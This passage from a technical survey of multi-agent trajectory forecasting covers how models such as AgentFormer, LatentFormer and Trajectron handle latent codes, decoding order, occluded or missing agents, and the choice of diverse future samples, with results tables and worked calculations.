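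*LatentFormer* (Amirloo, Rasouli and colleagues, 2022) returns to discrete codes. Each vehicle has 12 possible intentions, and each sampled trajectory follows one of them throughout. Since there are only 12, the model can compute the posterior exactly by Bayes' rule and needs no future encoder. Its decoder works step by step, like AgentFormer's, and attends to the predicted positions of all vehicles. Unlike AgentFormer, LatentFormer labels vehicles by number, so it has the ordering problem described in the previous section.

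One drawback of using a single code for the whole horizon is that it must already contain a decision the pedestrian won't make for another three seconds. *SocialVAE*, as described in *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), instead uses a new latent variable at each timestep. Amirloo and colleagues argue against that approach because they want a single mode per trajectory to represent an intention for the whole path.

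| Model | Code for each agent | What can affect one agent's path after the codes are drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | one of 25 values | its own code |
| ILVM | Gaussian | all agents' codes |
| AgentFormer | Gaussian, 32 numbers | all agents' codes and earlier predicted positions |
| Joint-β-cVAE | Gaussian, dependent on earlier agents' codes | its own code and those of earlier agents |
| LatentFormer | one of 12 values | its own intention and all agents' earlier predicted positions |

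### Decoding step by step or all at once

An autoregressive decoder can use the positions it has already predicted to predict later ones. If it predicts that the car starts to slow down at the third step, it can take this into account when predicting the pedestrians' fourth step. A one-shot decoder has to predict the whole interaction without using any predicted positions as input.

Amirloo and colleagues compared the two approaches in LatentFormer, forecasting three seconds on nuScenes:

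| Decoder | Closest-sample ADE | Closest-sample FDE | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.38 m | 0.72 m | 40 epochs |
| One-shot | 0.42 m | 1.05 m | 90 epochs |

The error at the last step was 46% higher with the one-shot decoder, while the average error was 11% higher. The 46% figure uses an autoregressive FDE of 0.72 m, although the main results table of Amirloo and colleagues gives 0.96 m. The lower value appears in two other tables and fits their reported diversity ratio, which is the average FDE divided by the smallest (1.81 / 0.72 = 2.51). They nonetheless suggest that the one-shot decoder may suit real vehicles better, because it can compute all steps in parallel.

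The main risk of an autoregressive decoder is that errors accumulate. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a factor a and adds a new error of 0.05 m. After twelve steps the error is 0.10 m if a = 0.5, 0.60 m if a = 1, and 1.98 m if a = 1.2. The final error depends mostly on whether the decoder has learned to correct earlier mistakes.

Teacher forcing, a common training method, supplies the true previous position at each step, so the decoder doesn't learn to handle its own errors, which it first encounters at test time. Casas and colleagues had to add random noise to the true positions in training before their autoregressive baselines became competitive. LatentFormer starts with teacher forcing and alternates it with training on its own predictions as it nears convergence. AgentFormer feeds its own predictions back throughout training. This is slower, since the twelve passes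 must run in sequence, but the decoder trains on the kind of input it will receive at test time.

Casas and colleagues also object that training partly on a model's own samples pushes each step's distribution towards one that ignores the earlier steps. This objection concerns models that sample a position at each step. It doesn't apply to AgentFormer, because the latent codes determine the whole trajectory and the loss compares that trajectory with the recorded one.

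Decoding is still slow at test time. Without storing intermediate results, AgentFormer's decoder processes 3 + 6 + … + 36 = 234 tokens for the crossing, compared with 36 for a one-shot decoder. The causal mask lets the decoder reuse the vectors for earlier steps, which removes most of the extra work, but the twelve passes still have to run one after another. Forecasting eight seconds at ten steps a second would take 80 passes. Yao describes how MotionLM, a forecaster that predicts motion as a sequence of discrete tokens, reduces the number of passes by generating one state every half second and interpolating between them.

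One-shot models can be fast for whole scenes. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) reports 38 milliseconds per multi-agent scene on a single Nvidia V100 GPU. ILVM-style decoders are also fast, though *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) found them slightly slower than models without a latent code, because the decoder processes every agent and lane once for each sampled future.

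The evidence on accuracy is inconclusive. ILVM had far fewer collisions than the autoregressive models Casas and colleagues tested, but those models also had different latent variables and output distributions. *DONUT* (2025) uses one autoregressive network for both the past and the future, and it beat an encoder-decoder baseline at single-agent forecasting on Argoverse 2, a driving benchmark. Each new prediction starts from up-to-date information about the agent, and training the model to predict further ahead than the next step requires improved the results further.

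## Agents that enter, leave or drop out of view

The description of AgentFormer so far has assumed that the same N agents are present at every step, which is seldom true of real tracks. At the crossing, a third pedestrian may walk out of a shop one second before the forecast, a cyclist may turn off into a side street, and a van may briefly hide one of the two people at the kerb. The tracker then produces sequences of different lengths, some with gaps.

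A cyclist who has left the scene no longer needs a forecast, though her movements may still explain why a car braked. A pedestrian who appeared late does need one, but the model has only two or three observations to work from. For a person hidden behind a van, the difficulty depends on when the gap in observations falls. *A Two-Block RNN-based Trajectory Prediction from Incomplete Trajectory* (2022) includes the case where a detector misses someone in the middle of a track, and the sightings before and after the gap narrow down where the person was. A gap that lasts until the present is harder because the forecaster doesn't know the person's current position. Such a track also looks the same as that of someone who has left, since both end a few steps before the present.

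### What a missing step does to a recurrent network

A recurrent network updates its hidden state once per input and has no other way to track time. If an observation is missing, the designer has to decide what to feed the network instead. Suppose a pedestrian walks at a steady 1.2 m/s, and a tracker that reports a position every 0.4 seconds misses the third of four.

| Treatment of the gap | Positions received (m) | Speeds they imply (m/s) |
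|---|---|---|
| No gap | 3.00, 3.48, 3.96, 4.44 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 |
| Skip the step | 3.00, 3.48, 4.44 | 1.2, 2.4 |
| Fill with zero | 3.00, 3.48, 0, 4.44 | 1.2, −8.7, 11.1 |
| Repeat the last position | 3.00, 3.48, 3.48, 4.44 | 1.2, 0, 2.4 |
| Interpolate | 3.00, 3.48, 3.96, 4.44 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 |

Skipping the missing time step makes a walking pedestrian appear to run. Padding it with zeros makes her appear to move to the origin and back at close to sprinting speed. Interpolation recovers her true position here, but only because she kept a constant speed. If she had hesitated for one step and then hurried, interpolation would have removed the hesitation, which may be the best clue to whether she is about to cross. Interpolation also needs a later observation. When the gap lasts until the present, the designer has to extrapolate, and the forecaster then processes the estimate as if it were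 a measurement.

A recurrent network can receive a flag for missing steps, or the time elapsed since the last observation, as an extra input. Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that recurrent networks need features for every timestep, while transformers don't, is therefore a little too strong. The network does have to learn what the flag means from training tracks with gaps. *ObsBridge* (2026), which forecasts from first-person video, includes a similar flag alongside each agent's positions, with a 0 or 1 for every step to show whether the agent was visible. Its training uses clean histories as targets, but in use the model receives only the corrupted ones.

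*MissFormer* (2021) puts a placeholder token in a transformer's input wherever an observation is missing, and the network learns to ignore it. On synthetic tracks with about one observation in ten missing, its estimates were almost as good as with none missing. This is a mild test, because at that rate most scattered gaps have observations on both sides.

### Fading edges in and out

In the Trajectron, one LSTM per type of neighbour reads the summed states of the neighbours of that type. Ivanovic and Pavone multiply the LSTM's output by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on how long ago an edge between two agents appeared or disappeared. In their example, the factor rises by 0.2 per step after an edge appears, reaching 1 after five steps. When the edge disappears, the factor falls from 1 to 0 in a single step. At test time the model needs only a counter for each pair of agents.

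The factor is meant to suppress flicker. Suppose a neighbour stands at the limit of the sensor's range, and the tracker repeatedly sees it for two steps and then loses it for one. Without the factor, its influence would go 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the forecast for the agent next to it would jump whenever it appeared or disappeared. With the factor, its influence goes 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0. The neighbour must stay visible for five steps in a row before its influence reaches 1.

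The same delay applies to agents that really have just appeared. At 0.4 seconds per step, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van takes two seconds to reach full influence on the forecast for the car, and a car at 7.5 m/s travels 15 m in that time. The example filter also handles missed detections badly. If a neighbour tracked for ten seconds is missed once, its influence drops from 1 to 0 and takes five steps to recover. A slower fall would help, but agents that really have left would then keep their influence for longer.

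The smoothing is also weaker when an agent already has neighbours of the same type. The model adds up the factors of all neighbours of one type, caps the total at 1, and applies the result to their combined LSTM output. If the car already has one pedestrian neighbour with a factor of 1, a new pedestrian with a factor of 0.2 raises the total to 1.2, which is capped at 1, so the new pedestrian's state enters the sum at full strength from its first step. The filter therefore suppresses flicker mainly for agents with few neighbours and does almost nothing in a crowd. Ivanovic and Pavone did not test the model with and without the filters, so it is unknown how much the filters help in practice.

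The Trajectron handles agents with short histories through its LSTMs, which can start at any step. Ivanovic and Pavone show one scene in which it makes reasonable forecasts from fewer observations than it had in training, while Social GAN's samples are widely scattered. They give no error figures for forecasts from short histories.

### Dropping the missing tokens

In the AgentFormer supplement, Yuan and colleagues propose leaving out the token of any agent missing at a given step, which removes the need for a filler value or a fading rule. Each remaining token still carries the time vector of its own step, so the network can still detect, for example, that two observations of one agent are three steps apart.

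If agent A is observed at all five steps, B at steps 1 to 3 and C at steps 3 to 5, the sequence has 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 tokens, rather than the 15 it would have if all three were present throughout. Self-attention then compares 11² = 121 pairs instead of 225.

The index rule for the mask, i mod N = j mod N, now fails, because the sequence no longer repeats every three places:

| Place in sequence, i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
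|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and step | A1 | B1 | A2 | B2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | A4 | C4 | A5 | C5 |
| i mod 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The old rule would put A1, B2, C3 and A5 together as one agent. The replacement compares identities directly:

Mᵢⱼ = 1 if Agent(i) = Agent(j), and 0 otherwise

Agent(i) is the tracker's label for the agent of token i. The correct mask has 5² + 3² + 3² = 43 entries equal to 1 out of 121. The index rule would produce 41, but only 15 of them would be correct, and 11 of those compare a token with itself. It would miss 28 same-agent pairs and wrongly mark 26 pairs from different agents, so 54 of the 121 entries would be wrong. The network would then apply its "same agent" weights to tokens from different agents.

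AgentFormer only checks whether two agent labels match, so the labels don't impose an order on the agents. However, it depends on the tracker to keep each agent's label consistent. If the tracker loses someone behind a van and gives her a new label when she reappears, AgentFormer receives her as two people with short histories.

Each agent's state also includes its velocity. This can't be calculated from positions when the previous one is missing, as it is for C at step 3. Unless the tracker measures velocity itself, the designer still has to fill in that part of the token.

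### What the supplement leaves open

Yuan and colleagues report no experiment on scenes like this, and their proposal covers only the history. The decoder starts from each agent's position at the current step and predicts offsets from it. If step 5 is the present, C can start normally, but B has no starting point. The origin of the coordinates and the distance limit on attention also depend on positions at the current step, so keeping B's three tokens as context for the other agents requires a new rule for whether B is within range.

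Agents that arrive during the forecast horizon don't appear in the forecast, because the decoder only extends the tracks of agents it already has. A car at 15 m/s covers 90 m in six seconds, so it could start well outside the scene and still enter it. Displacement errors are computed only for agents the model forecasts, so they don't penalise the omission. The decoder doesn't remove agents either, so a car that turns into a garage after two seconds still receives predicted positions for all six seconds.

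The released code is stricter than the supplement because it requires tracks to be complete, or filled in, before they enter the model. Féry (2024), in *Toward Occlusion Capable Human Trajectory Prediction*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that the code stacks the agents' tracks into one block and infers each token's time and agent from its place in that block. The code repeats each step's time vector once per agent, so it would produce 15 time vectors for the 11 tokens in the example above.

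Féry rewrote this part to use two extra lists that record each token's agent and timestep. The code builds the time vectors and the mask from these lists. This is the method described in the supplement, and it required substantial changes to the code. Féry also kept AgentFormer's limit of 32 agents per scene and dropped those furthest from the centre when there were more, so some agents in a dense crowd are missing even when the tracker detects everyone.

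### Histories shorter than in training

A transformer that accepts a short history may still forecast poorly from it. Xu and Fu (2024), in *Adapting to Length Shift*, trained AgentFormer on nuScenes with the usual four observed steps and tested it with two or three. For comparison, they trained a separate copy for each length. Their method, FlexiLength, trains one model on all three lengths. The table gives ADE / FDE in metres for the closest of five samples.

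| Model | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer trained on 4 steps | 2.26 / 4.53 | 2.00 / 4.10 | 1.86 / 3.89 |
| Separate AgentFormer for each length | 2.02 / 4.23 | 1.93 / 3.97 | 1.86 / 3.89 |
| AgentFormer trained on randomly chosen lengths | 2.14 / 4.38 | 1.98 / 4.05 | 1.94 / 3.91 |
| FlexiLength | 1.92 / 3.91 | 1.88 / 3.89 | 1.83 / 3.78 |

Cutting the history from four steps to two raises the average error by 0.40 m. The copy trained on two steps gets the same input, but its error is only 0.16 m higher than the four-step model's error with the full history. So about 0.16 m of the increase comes from the missing observations, and the other 0.24 m comes from testing the model on a history length it didn't train on. Xu and Fu found the same kind of gap on ETH/UCY when they trained on eight steps and tested on two, four and six.

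One of the two causes they name is the time vector. AgentFormer computes it from t + H, so steps are numbered from 0 at the start of the history. With four steps of history, the present is number 3. If the history has only two steps and the numbering restarts, the present becomes number 1, which in training belonged to an observation one second old. Dropping tokens avoids this problem as long as the window keeps its length, because a car that appeared half a second ago then correctly has tokens numbered 2 and 3.

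The other suspected cause is layer normalisation, an operation in the transformer that rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread and then applies a learned scale and shift. Xu and Fu found that the means and spreads in layer normalisation differed between copies of AgentFormer trained on two, six and eight steps. This is weak evidence by itself, since separately trained copies may differ for other reasons.

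FlexiLength shares nearly all weights between the three lengths but gives each its own time encoding and normalisation. The four-step version learns from the true futures, and the two shorter ones learn to reproduce its predicted distribution. Without separate time encodings, the average error at two steps was 2.13 m instead of 1.92 m, and without separate normalisation it was 2.12 m, so both seem to matter. Without the training signal from the four-step version, the error was 2.23 m, almost as high as the unmodified model's. This is expected because the shorter versions have no other training signal in the loss as Xu and Fu write it.

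The gain at two steps is large, but the gain at four steps, 0.03 m or 1.6%, is small enough to be chance. When Féry trained five copies of AgentFormer on another dataset, changing only the random seed, their average errors differed by up to 2%. A more practical limitation is that Xu and Fu shorten every agent's history equally, and FlexiLength selects one version of the network according to the length. But at the crossing, the car may have four observations and the pedestrian from the shop only two.

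### Random gaps in the history

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the supplement's idea in *Joint Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction through Posterior Sampling*. They took the released Joint AgentFormer, the version retrained with losses for the whole scene, and used attention masks to hide random steps of the history on ETH/UCY, always keeping the current one. They did not retrain it for this test. They compared it with their own model, GFTD, a diffusion model (one that generates a sample by removing noise in stages) that learns past and future together and so can fill in whatever is missing. The figures are JADE / JFDE in metres for the best of 20 samples, without AgentFormer's trajectory sampler.

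| Share of history missing | Joint AgentFormer | GFTD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 / 0.741 | 0.395 / 0.752 |
| 25% | 0.407 / 0.766 | 0.403 / 0.764 |
| 50% | 0.440 / 0.823 | 0.406 / 0.773 |
| 75% | 0.499 / 0.906 | 0.430 / 0.808 |

AgentFormer's average error rises by 5%, 13% and 29%, and GFTD's by 9% at most. Lin and colleagues write that AgentFormer "fails to produce plausible predictions" when much of the history is missing, which is stronger than their results support. They point out that GFTD with 75% of the history missing still beats Social GAN with a complete history (0.589 m), but so does AgentFormer, at 0.499 m. Part of AgentFormer's increase in error may come from the way they hid the steps. Its prior network averages each agent's vectors over time, and they don't say whether they left the blank steps out of that average.

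Another experiment added random errors to the observed positions instead of removing any. With a standard deviation of 15 cm, Joint AgentFormer's average error rose to 0.688 m, well above the 0.499 m it had with three quarters of the history missing. The two tests are not strictly comparable, since the current position stayed accurate in only one of them, but they suggest that AgentFormer predicts better from a few accurate observations than from many inaccurate ones, which is a reason not to fill gaps with rough guesses.

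### Forecasting someone who is hidden now

None of these tests covers a person hidden behind a van when the forecast is made. Féry changed AgentFormer's decoder to handle this case and called the result OcclusionFormer. Decoding starts from the earliest of the agents' last observations and moves forward one step at a time. Each other agent joins when decoding reaches its own last observation. For a person last seen three steps ago, the model first predicts the three unseen past positions and then the twelve future ones. The predicted past positions overlap in time with other agents' observations, so Féry also made the time vectors consistent between the encoders and the decoder, which they are not in AgentFormer.

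The tests used the Stanford Drone Dataset, with tracks of pedestrians, cyclists and skateboarders converted to metres. With complete histories, five trained copies of OcclusionFormer had an average closest-of-20 ADE / FDE of 0.414 / 0.736 m, against 0.409 / 0.722 m for five copies of AgentFormer, so the new abilities barely reduced accuracy. To create gaps, Féry placed a virtual observer and a virtual wall in each recorded scene and deleted the observations behind the wall. In the test scenes this left 11,971 of 103,191 tracks hidden at the current step, for one to six steps. The table covers only those tracks and gives ADE / FDE in metres over the future steps.

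| Histories in training | Histories in the test | Closest of 20 samples | Average over 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 0.503 / 0.885 | 2.465 / 5.312 |
| Complete | Hidden at present | 1.482 / 1.503 | 4.487 / 7.671 |
| Hidden at present | Hidden at present | 0.830 / 1.285 | 4.096 / 7.315 |
| Complete | Gaps filled by a simple rule | 0.866 / 1.182 | 2.870 / 5.650 |

The second row is consistent with Xu and Fu's result. The network's structure suits hidden agents, but when its training data contains none, its average error is almost three times as high as with complete histories. Training on hidden agents reduces the increase to 65%. Each additional hidden step (0.4 seconds) adds about 9 cm to the closest-sample errors. The best of the 20 samples puts the hidden person 18 cm from the true current position, and the average sample is 83 cm off.

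The last row weakens the case against filling gaps. A simple rule fills them by interpolation inside a track and by constant velocity when they reach the present. With this rule, a model trained only on complete tracks does about as well as the one trained on hidden agents. It is slightly worse on average error, better on final error, and much better on the average over all samples. Féry argues that the comparison favors the rule, because the rule gives every forecast one guessed starting position and so a shorter stretch to predict. The rule also stops the model from considering that the person may have turned or stopped behind the van, which matters for safety even if it rarely affects the error. On this evidence, handling gaps directly is a way to represent uncertainty about the present, but it is little or no more accurate than a simple guess.

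Another clue to a hidden person's position is that they must be somewhere the sensors can't see. Féry gave the network a map of the hidden area and a loss that penalises predicted past positions outside it. The training data for this experiment consisted of scenes where a constant-velocity guess would have put the person in plain view. The share of samples that placed the person inside the hidden area rose from 88% to 98%, and the average sample improved, but the error of the closest sample rose slightly, from 0.94 m to 0.99 m. Féry's plots show that the closest sample got worse because some samples begin with a sudden turn into the hidden area, which satisfies the loss but sends the rest of the path in the wrong direction.

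### Simulations longer than the forecast horizon

A fixed set of agents is tolerable for a six-second forecast, but not for a simulation that runs for minutes. A self-driving car travelling at 10 m/s covers 600 m in one minute, leaving every parked car and pedestrian that started within 100 m of it far behind. If the simulator never adds agents, the car ends up on an empty road, and the test gives little information about its driving.

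Agents are easy to remove, for instance once they pass a set distance from the car, but adding them requires a model of how many should appear, where, and with what speed and past motion. In the junction simulation by Ranjan and colleagues, every vehicle began with true motion, so the forecaster never had to predict when or where one should appear.

AgentFormer's sequence could accommodate new agents, because neither the time vectors nor the identity mask requires a constant number of agents. Féry's decoder already lets agents join partway through decoding, when it reaches their last observation, and a new agent could join in the same way. But it would start with a single token and no past, and even two-step histories increased AgentFormer's error by 0.40 m on nuScenes. A simulator built this way would need either an invented but plausible history for each new agent or a model trained on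 agents without one.

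## Choosing a small set of diverse futures

A planner has time to consider only a few futures, so the choice of latent codes matters. The simplest method is to draw K independent sets of codes from the prior.

### Random draws

If an outcome has probability p, the chance that K independent draws include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb steps out in front of the car with probability 0.05. The chance that at least one draw shows this is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% with five draws and 64% with twenty, and it takes 59 draws to reach 95%. On average, 19 of every 20 draws show her waiting, and most of these add nothing to the first. Rare combinations are even harder to find. If two unrelated pedestrians each step out with probability 0.05, there is only a 5% chance that twenty draws include a scene where both do.

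*DLow* (Yuan and Kitani, 2020), the method that AgentFormer adapts, gives two reasons why random samples can lack diversity. Independent draws can't avoid outcomes that other draws already cover, and most draws land on likely outcomes.

Ma, Inala and colleagues (2020), in *Likelihood-Based Diverse Sampling for Trajectory Forecasting*, describe an intersection where 90% of the cars in the training data turn right and 10% go straight. They trained a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns random noise into a trajectory and can calculate its exact probability density. None of 100 random samples from the flow went straight. If it had learned the correct 10%, this would happen in only about one of every 38,000 sets of 100 samples. The flow must have assigned going straight a probability well below 10%, so random sampling was only part of the problem.

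### The variety loss

Social GAN addresses the problem in training. Gupta and colleagues found that their generator gave nearly the same forecast whatever noise it received, so they added the variety loss:

L = min over k of ‖Y − Ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾‖

For each training example, the generator produces K forecasts Ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ from different noise vectors, and only the one closest to the recorded future Y contributes to the loss. If a pedestrian waited in the recording, the loss does not penalise forecasts in which she crosses, so the generator can keep producing them to match recordings in which pedestrians cross. Penalising every forecast would pull them all towards the average future.

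On ETH/UCY, a model trained without the variety loss had an average displacement error of 0.74 m for 4.8-second forecasts with one sample, and 0.67 m with the closest of 20. Training with the variety loss at K = 20 reduced the error to 0.58 m. Drawing more samples from the first model therefore helped a little, although Gupta and colleagues write that it does not improve accuracy. With 100 samples in training and testing, errors were 33% lower on average.

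### How the variety loss distorts probabilities

Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, show that a model trained with this loss does not learn the true distribution. Divide the possible outcomes into small bins, and let pᵢ be the true probability of bin i and qᵢ the model's. Of N samples, about N·qᵢ fall in bin i. In one dimension, the distance from the recorded outcome to the nearest of them is roughly proportional to 1/(N·qᵢ), so the expected loss is proportional to

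Σᵢ pᵢ / qᵢ

With the constraint that the qᵢ add up to 1, the minimum is at qᵢ proportional to √pᵢ.

Suppose the pedestrian's two outcomes have probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, with the same spread around each. The square roots of these probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.81 and 0.19, so the model makes the rare outcome almost four times as likely as it is. Five draws from the model then include the rare outcome 64% of the time, the same as twenty draws from the true distribution. The loss improves coverage by overstating the probability of the rare outcome, and best-of-K scoring uses the same formula, so it can rank such a model above one with correct probabilities.

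The size of the distortion is less certain outside one dimension. In d dimensions, the distance to the nearest sample shrinks only as N^(−1/d), and the same calculation gives qᵢ proportional to pᵢ^(d/(d+1)). The exponent is 1/2 for d = 1 and approaches 1 as d grows, where 1 means no distortion. Zador's theorem, a classical result on how many optimally placed points spread out, gives the same exponent, and *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (2024) uses it to analyse losses of this kind. However, Thiede and Brahma also found a best exponent near 0.5 in a ten-dimensional test. The difference may arise because the calculation assumes a very large N.

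They also tested the effect on recorded highway traffic, training with 100 samples per example. They estimated the model's density for a car's position at each step and raised it to various powers. The recorded positions were most probable at a power of 2.00, which undoes a square root. At the last step, 4.8 seconds ahead, squaring the density raised the average log-likelihood from −5.50 to −5.12, so the density at the true position was about 1.5 times higher.

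On Zara1, the correction helped Social GAN only at the first two steps. From the third step on, the best power was below 1, which Thiede and Brahma take as a sign that the model had not learned the distribution well enough. Squaring a density can restore the right proportions between outcomes, but it makes the forecast worse if the model puts the outcomes in the wrong places.

AgentFormer's CVAE training includes the variety loss, so its prior samples may over-represent rare outcomes even before the trajectory sampler changes them.

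### AgentFormer's trajectory sampler

DLow leaves the trained forecaster unchanged and learns which codes to give it. After training the CVAE, Yuan and colleagues freeze its weights and train a small network, the trajectory sampler, for 50 more epochs. The sampler averages each agent's past vectors over time, as the prior network does, and outputs K matrices A and K vectors b for that agent. Each pair turns the same random noise into a different code:

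zₙ⁽ᵏ⁾ = Aₙ⁽ᵏ⁾ εₙ + bₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, with εₙ drawn from a standard normal distribution

To generate 20 futures for the three agents at the crossing, the sampler draws one noise vector per agent and applies 20 linear maps to each vector, 60 in total. Drawing new noise gives a new set of 20 futures.

Codes that share the same noise can be made to differ from one another. For example, suppose a code is a single number with a standard normal prior, and positive values decode to passing an obstacle on the left and negative values to passing it on the right. The maps z⁽¹⁾ = ε and z⁽²⁾ = −ε always give one code for each side, while two independent draws do so only half the time. Each code alone still follows the prior exactly. Yuan and Kitani point out that any map that only rotates or reflects the noise preserves the prior in this way.

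The sampler's loss has three terms:

min over k of ‖Ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ − Y‖²

\+ Σₙ Σₖ KL( r(zₙ⁽ᵏ⁾) ‖ p(zₙ) )

\+ 1/(K(K−1)) · Σ over pairs i ≠ j of exp( −‖Ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ − Ŷ⁽ʲ⁾‖² / σ_d )

Here r is the distribution of codes that a map produces and p is the CVAE's prior. (The published AgentFormer formula omits the sum over k in the second term, but the original DLow formula includes it.)

The first term is the variety loss again, but here it adjusts only the sampler. As printed, it selects one sample for the whole scene. Weng and colleagues instead take the minimum separately for each agent, and they add a joint version whose results appear in a later section.

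The KL term keeps the codes in the region where the decoder was trained. In the one-number example, suppose the decoder produces a rare outcome only when z is above 1.645, which has a prior probability of 5%. A map with A = 0.3 and b = 2.2 produces a z above that threshold 97% of the time, but its KL divergence from the prior is 3.2 nats. The sampler can therefore reserve one of its futures for a rare outcome only if that future's code distribution departs from the prior.

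The third term penalises pairs of similar futures. On ETH/UCY its scale σ_d is 5, so two identical futures contribute exp(0) = 1, a pair with a squared distance of 5 contributes exp(−1) = 0.37, and a pair with a squared distance of 20 contributes exp(−4) = 0.018. For one pedestrian over twelve steps, the last two pairs have constant gaps of 0.65 m and 1.29 m. The term therefore pushes near-duplicates apart but has almost no effect on futures that already differ by more than about a metre. On nuScenes, where vehicles cover more ground, σ_d is 20.

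### What the sampler improves

Yuan and Kitani tested the terms with 50 samples on a different task, forecasting a person's body pose over two seconds. They measured diversity as the average distance between pairs of samples.

| Terms used besides the KL term | Diversity | Error of the closest sample |
|---|---|---|
| Closest sample and similarity penalty | 11.7 | 0.425 |
| Similarity penalty only | 13.1 | 0.546 |
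| Closest sample only | 6.8 | 0.432 |
| Neither | 6.4 | 0.520 |

Removing the similarity penalty reduced diversity by more than 40% but raised best-of-K error by less than 2%. Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from training the sampler directly on that error, so a low best-of-K error is weak evidence that the futures are varied.

Yuan and colleagues do not report results for AgentFormer without the sampler, but results from two other teams allow a rough comparison. Joint AgentFormer had a JADE / JFDE of 0.388 / 0.741 m without the sampler when Lin and colleagues tested it on complete histories, while Weng and colleagues report 0.357 / 0.672 m with the sampler. This suggests that the sampler reduces the error by 8 to 9%, although the two teams may have run their tests differently.

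### Futures without probabilities

The sampler produces a fixed number of outputs, K, and has to be trained for that number. Yuan and colleagues' released code includes separate nuScenes models for 5 and 10 samples, and a user who wants 8 has to train another model. Random sampling from the prior works for any K without retraining.

The K futures also come without probabilities, and a future's share of the set is not its probability. If one of five futures shows a pedestrian stepping out, that future makes up 20% of the set whether the CVAE gives it a probability of 5% or 0.5%. Each latent code would still be a fair draw from the prior if the KL term were exactly zero, but the loss only penalises departures from the prior.

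A planner that weighs risks needs to know how likely each future is. Suppose slowing down now carries a penalty of 1 unit for delay and discomfort, while keeping speed carries a penalty of 10 units if the pedestrian steps out and none otherwise. If the pedestrian steps out with a probability of 5%, keeping speed has an expected penalty of 0.5, so it is better than slowing down. If the planner treats the five futures as equally likely, the expected penalty rises to 2, and it brakes for every pedestrian at a kerb. Omitting the rare future would reduce the expected penalty to zero, which is a more dangerous mistake. A planner that only has to avoid a collision in every listed future needs no probabilities, but one very unlikely future may leave it with no acceptable path.

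Thiede and Brahma describe a common planning method that needs probabilities at every step. The planner lays a grid over the road, gives each cell a penalty based on how likely it is to contain another road user at that moment, and looks for the path with the lowest total penalty. Trajectron++ can supply these probabilities directly because its codes are discrete.

There is little direct evidence of how badly DLow distorts probabilities. Yuan and colleagues report only the displacement errors of the closest sample, which ignore probability. Log-likelihood is the obvious alternative, but Weng and colleagues object that when each recording has only one future, it does not reward plausible futures missing from the data. This is true of behaviour that never appears in the dataset. But if an outcome follows 5% of similar histories, the average log-likelihood is highest when the model assigns it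 a probability of 5%.

One way to recover probabilities is to draw many codes from the original prior, decode them, and count how many of the resulting futures are closest to each of the K chosen ones. The outcomes closest to a chosen future form its Voronoi cell. *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* proposes an estimator based on these cells that keeps the well-spread points and recovers the distribution. For AgentFormer, the counting method would require hundreds of extra decoder runs per scene, and its probabilities would be no more accurate than the CVAE's.

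### Samplers for other trained forecasters

Ma and colleagues argue that DLow's linear maps limit what the sampler can learn, and that its loss needs the true future. Their sampler, LDS, is a three-layer network that produces K codes at once for a trained flow or CVAE. It maximises the probability of each future under that model, plus the squared distance between the two closest endpoints in the set. At the intersection, two samples from LDS covered both turning right and going straight.

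Ma and colleagues chose the smallest distance between any two futures because maximising the average distance made all the futures identical except one, which was far away. DLow's exponential penalty is less prone to this problem. It averages 0.6 when four of five futures are identical and the fifth is far away, and almost 0 when all five are well apart. LDS needs no recorded future, so it can also train on the scene in front of the car. Ma and colleagues report that it beat DLow on nuScenes and on Forking Paths, a simulated dataset in which several people each drew a future for the same pedestrian.

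In *Non-Probability Sampling Network for Stochastic Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bae, Park and Jeon (2022) tested two replacements for random sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling needs no training. It takes codes from a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills the space more evenly than random points, and scrambles them randomly so that each point is an unbiased sample. The other replacement, NPSN, is a network with 5,128 parameters that computes the codes from the pedestrians' past tracks. Its loss combines the error of the closest sample with a penalty on codes that lie close together. The table gives the average ADE on ETH/UCY, in metres, for the closest of 20 samples.

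| Forecaster | Random numbers per sample | Random | Quasi-Monte Carlo | NPSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 2 | 0.447 | 0.384 | 0.280 |
| SGCN | 2 | 0.352 | 0.291 | 0.213 |
| Social GAN | 8 | 0.530 | 0.526 | 0.501 |
| STGAT | 16 | 0.444 | 0.436 | 0.419 |
| PECNet | 16 | 0.321 | 0.312 | 0.279 |
| Trajectron++ | 25 | 0.305 | 0.297 | 0.258 |

The first two forecasters output a Gaussian distribution over positions, and PECNet is a CVAE that first predicts where a pedestrian will end up. SGCN is less accurate than Trajectron++ with random sampling but more accurate with NPSN. Neither forecaster has changed, so best-of-20 rankings partly depend on the sampler.

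Social GAN and STGAT gained least from NPSN. Both train with the variety loss, which may already have spread out their samples. Bae and colleagues instead suggest that the two models' latent spaces are harder to separate into distinct behaviours.

Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling improves coverage without distorting the distribution, but Bae and colleagues explain that it may do no better than random sampling unless the number of samples exceeds 2ˢ, where s is the number of random numbers per sample. AgentFormer uses 32 per agent, and 2³² is about 4 billion, so the method would probably help it very little.

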